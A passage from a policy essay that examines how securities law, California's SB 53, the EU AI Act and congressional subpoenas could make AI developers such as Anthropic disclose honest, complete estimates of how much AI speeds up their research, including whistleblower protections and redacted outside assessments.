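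The penalties also differ greatly. Figures in Rijo imply that Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about $33 billion. A fine of 3% of its full-year revenue could therefore exceed $1 billion, about a thousand times the maximum for a single violation in California. One California fine would be less than 0.002% of the $56 billion or more that Anthropic planned to raise from its share sale. Anthropic would probably worry more about embarrassment or the risk of losing a customer than about such a fine.

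### Employees who know both figures

Employees may be the only people who know that a published estimate differs from what a company believes. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the authorities, or certain people inside the company, about a violation or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates on the company's response.

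Many of the people who know most about research speed are outside this group. For example, an engineer who tracks how quickly experiments run may have no formal safety role. An older California law more broadly protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law, but the engineer would have to judge whether a true but evasive statement was illegal, which few engineers could do without legal advice.

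Anthropic's own rules partly help with this problem. In March, Anthropic published an updated policy on reporting breaches of its safety framework, adding more channels and a way for employees to ask informally about possible violations. An employee could use it to question the phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" without accusing a colleague, but the company would be answering a question about its own conduct.

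Under federal securities law, someone whose information leads to SEC penalties of more than $1 million can also receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. Federal law protects employees of listed companies from retaliation when they report suspected fraud against shareholders. These rules are most useful against exaggeration, because an employee who thinks a developer has hidden a dangerous speedup would have to show that investors were misled, even though many investors would consider the speedup good news.

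### Testing the laws on three cases

| Legal tool | A true but flattering code figure | An estimate of 1.97 reported as below 2 | A redacted finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for the offering document | Only if its context misleads investors | Unlikely, since buyers would not usually lose | Only if leaving it out misleads investors |
| Rule 10b-5 | Only if the speaker knew it would mislead, or was reckless | Possibly, for people who sold too cheaply | Only if it makes another statement misleading |
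| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No | Possibly | Developer must explain redactions in its own required documents |
| EU AI Act | No | Yes, if the evasive answer goes to officials who asked | Officials can demand information |
| Congressional subpoena | Can obtain the underlying records | Can obtain the private estimate | Can obtain the evidence |

Anthropic's eightfold figure would be hard to challenge under existing laws. The count was apparently accurate, and the company said in the same essay that the figure almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. A court would consider the whole essay, even though many people saw only the number. Consumer law could apply if a salesperson cited the figure without the caveat and promised customers a similar gain.

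The second case resembles Anthropic's August report, whose public version left out a central estimate just below 2. Under SB 53, a prosecutor could argue that "not yet by a factor of 2" misled readers about how close the company was to its threshold. The company could reply that the statement was true, that its estimate was uncertain, that it had given an outside reviewer the fuller version, and that METR agreed the catastrophic risk was low. The good-faith exception would probably make the case hard to win, and the penalty would be at most $1 million per violation.

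The result could be different if an official had asked for the estimate, because a precise question leaves a developer less room for convenient phrasing than a general duty to be honest does. Suppose the EU's AI Office formally asked a developer for its best estimate of AI's effect on its pace of progress, and the developer answered "less than 2" when its records showed 1.97. That answer would be incomplete in a way that is punishable under the Act.

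SB 53 partly addresses redactions. It lets a developer remove information such as trade secrets from a document that the law requires it to publish. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as its reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the full version for five years. These rules do not obviously extend to a report by an outside reviewer, such as METR's assessment, so the public would have no right to the evidence that Anthropic removed from it.

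Some conduct breaks none of these laws. No existing law requires a developer to publish an estimate of its research speedup, so staying silent usually breaks no rule. A developer can also openly raise its threshold before crossing it. If its staff honestly choose the more convenient of two reasonable methods every time, nobody has lied, even though the published figures will be consistently too low or too high.

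### Requiring an estimate

A law could address nondisclosure by requiring every large developer to report the same quantities. Pistillo and colleagues complain that developers disclose how much research they have handed to AI "voluntarily, sporadically, and each according to its own metrics". They propose that the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a US government body, set up a task force to write a minimum reporting standard quickly. Companies would report the quantities directly to the government, include them in the safety reports that state and federal laws call for, or do both.

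A disclosure standard would have to be very specific. Anthropic reports that AI does at least large parts of the work in over 90% of the company's research but leads only 26% of it. If a law merely required companies to report "the share of research automated", a company could truthfully report whichever figure it preferred.

The proposal concentrates on who reviews AI agents' work and who makes decisions. Officials would learn more about the loss of human control from this information than from a speedup figure. It would be less useful for checking whether a developer had doubled its pace, because AI can speed up research a great deal while people still make every important decision. A disclosure law would need to require developers to report their pace separately, along with the baseline and the uncertainty.

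If a high mandatory estimate automatically led to a fine or a pause, developers would have the same reason to understate AI's contribution as they have under a burdensome safety framework. Lawmakers could reduce this incentive by punishing incomplete reports more severely than high estimates.

### The proposal to subpoena Anthropic

Congress could obtain some of the missing evidence without passing a law. After METR published its redacted assessment, the journalist Kelsey Piper proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Mowshowitz backed the idea and suggested that lawmakers should want the full report and everything else Anthropic and Amodei "know and really think" about the acceleration.

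A congressional committee can demand documents and testimony for an investigation that could inform legislation. It does not need to suspect a crime or accept trade secrecy as a reason to refuse. People who defy a subpoena risk prosecution for contempt, and those who knowingly lie to Congress can go to prison. METR has published a table of what it saw but could not discuss, so a committee would know what to ask for, and it could also subpoena METR.

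The most direct way to learn what a redaction conceals is for a committee to read the evidence in private. The committee could hire experts to assess the evidence and publish only a conclusion, such as whether the hidden material supports METR's estimate of about 2. It could also ask for the drafts of Anthropic's August report, which would show who removed the central estimate and why.

But committees are political, and their members may prefer a dramatic hearing to a careful estimate. Their staff can leak, and members of Congress have constitutional protection for what they reveal in official proceedings. If details of Anthropic's training methods got out, competitors could use them to move faster, which is the harm the company said its redactions were meant to prevent.

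A subpoena to Anthropic alone would also punish the developer that had given outsiders the most access. Lawmakers know what to demand from Anthropic largely because it gave METR access. Other developers might conclude that it is safest to refuse outside assessment. Congress could avoid discouraging such assessments by also asking OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's AI division for the same things: their latest internal estimates, the records behind them and any earlier versions.
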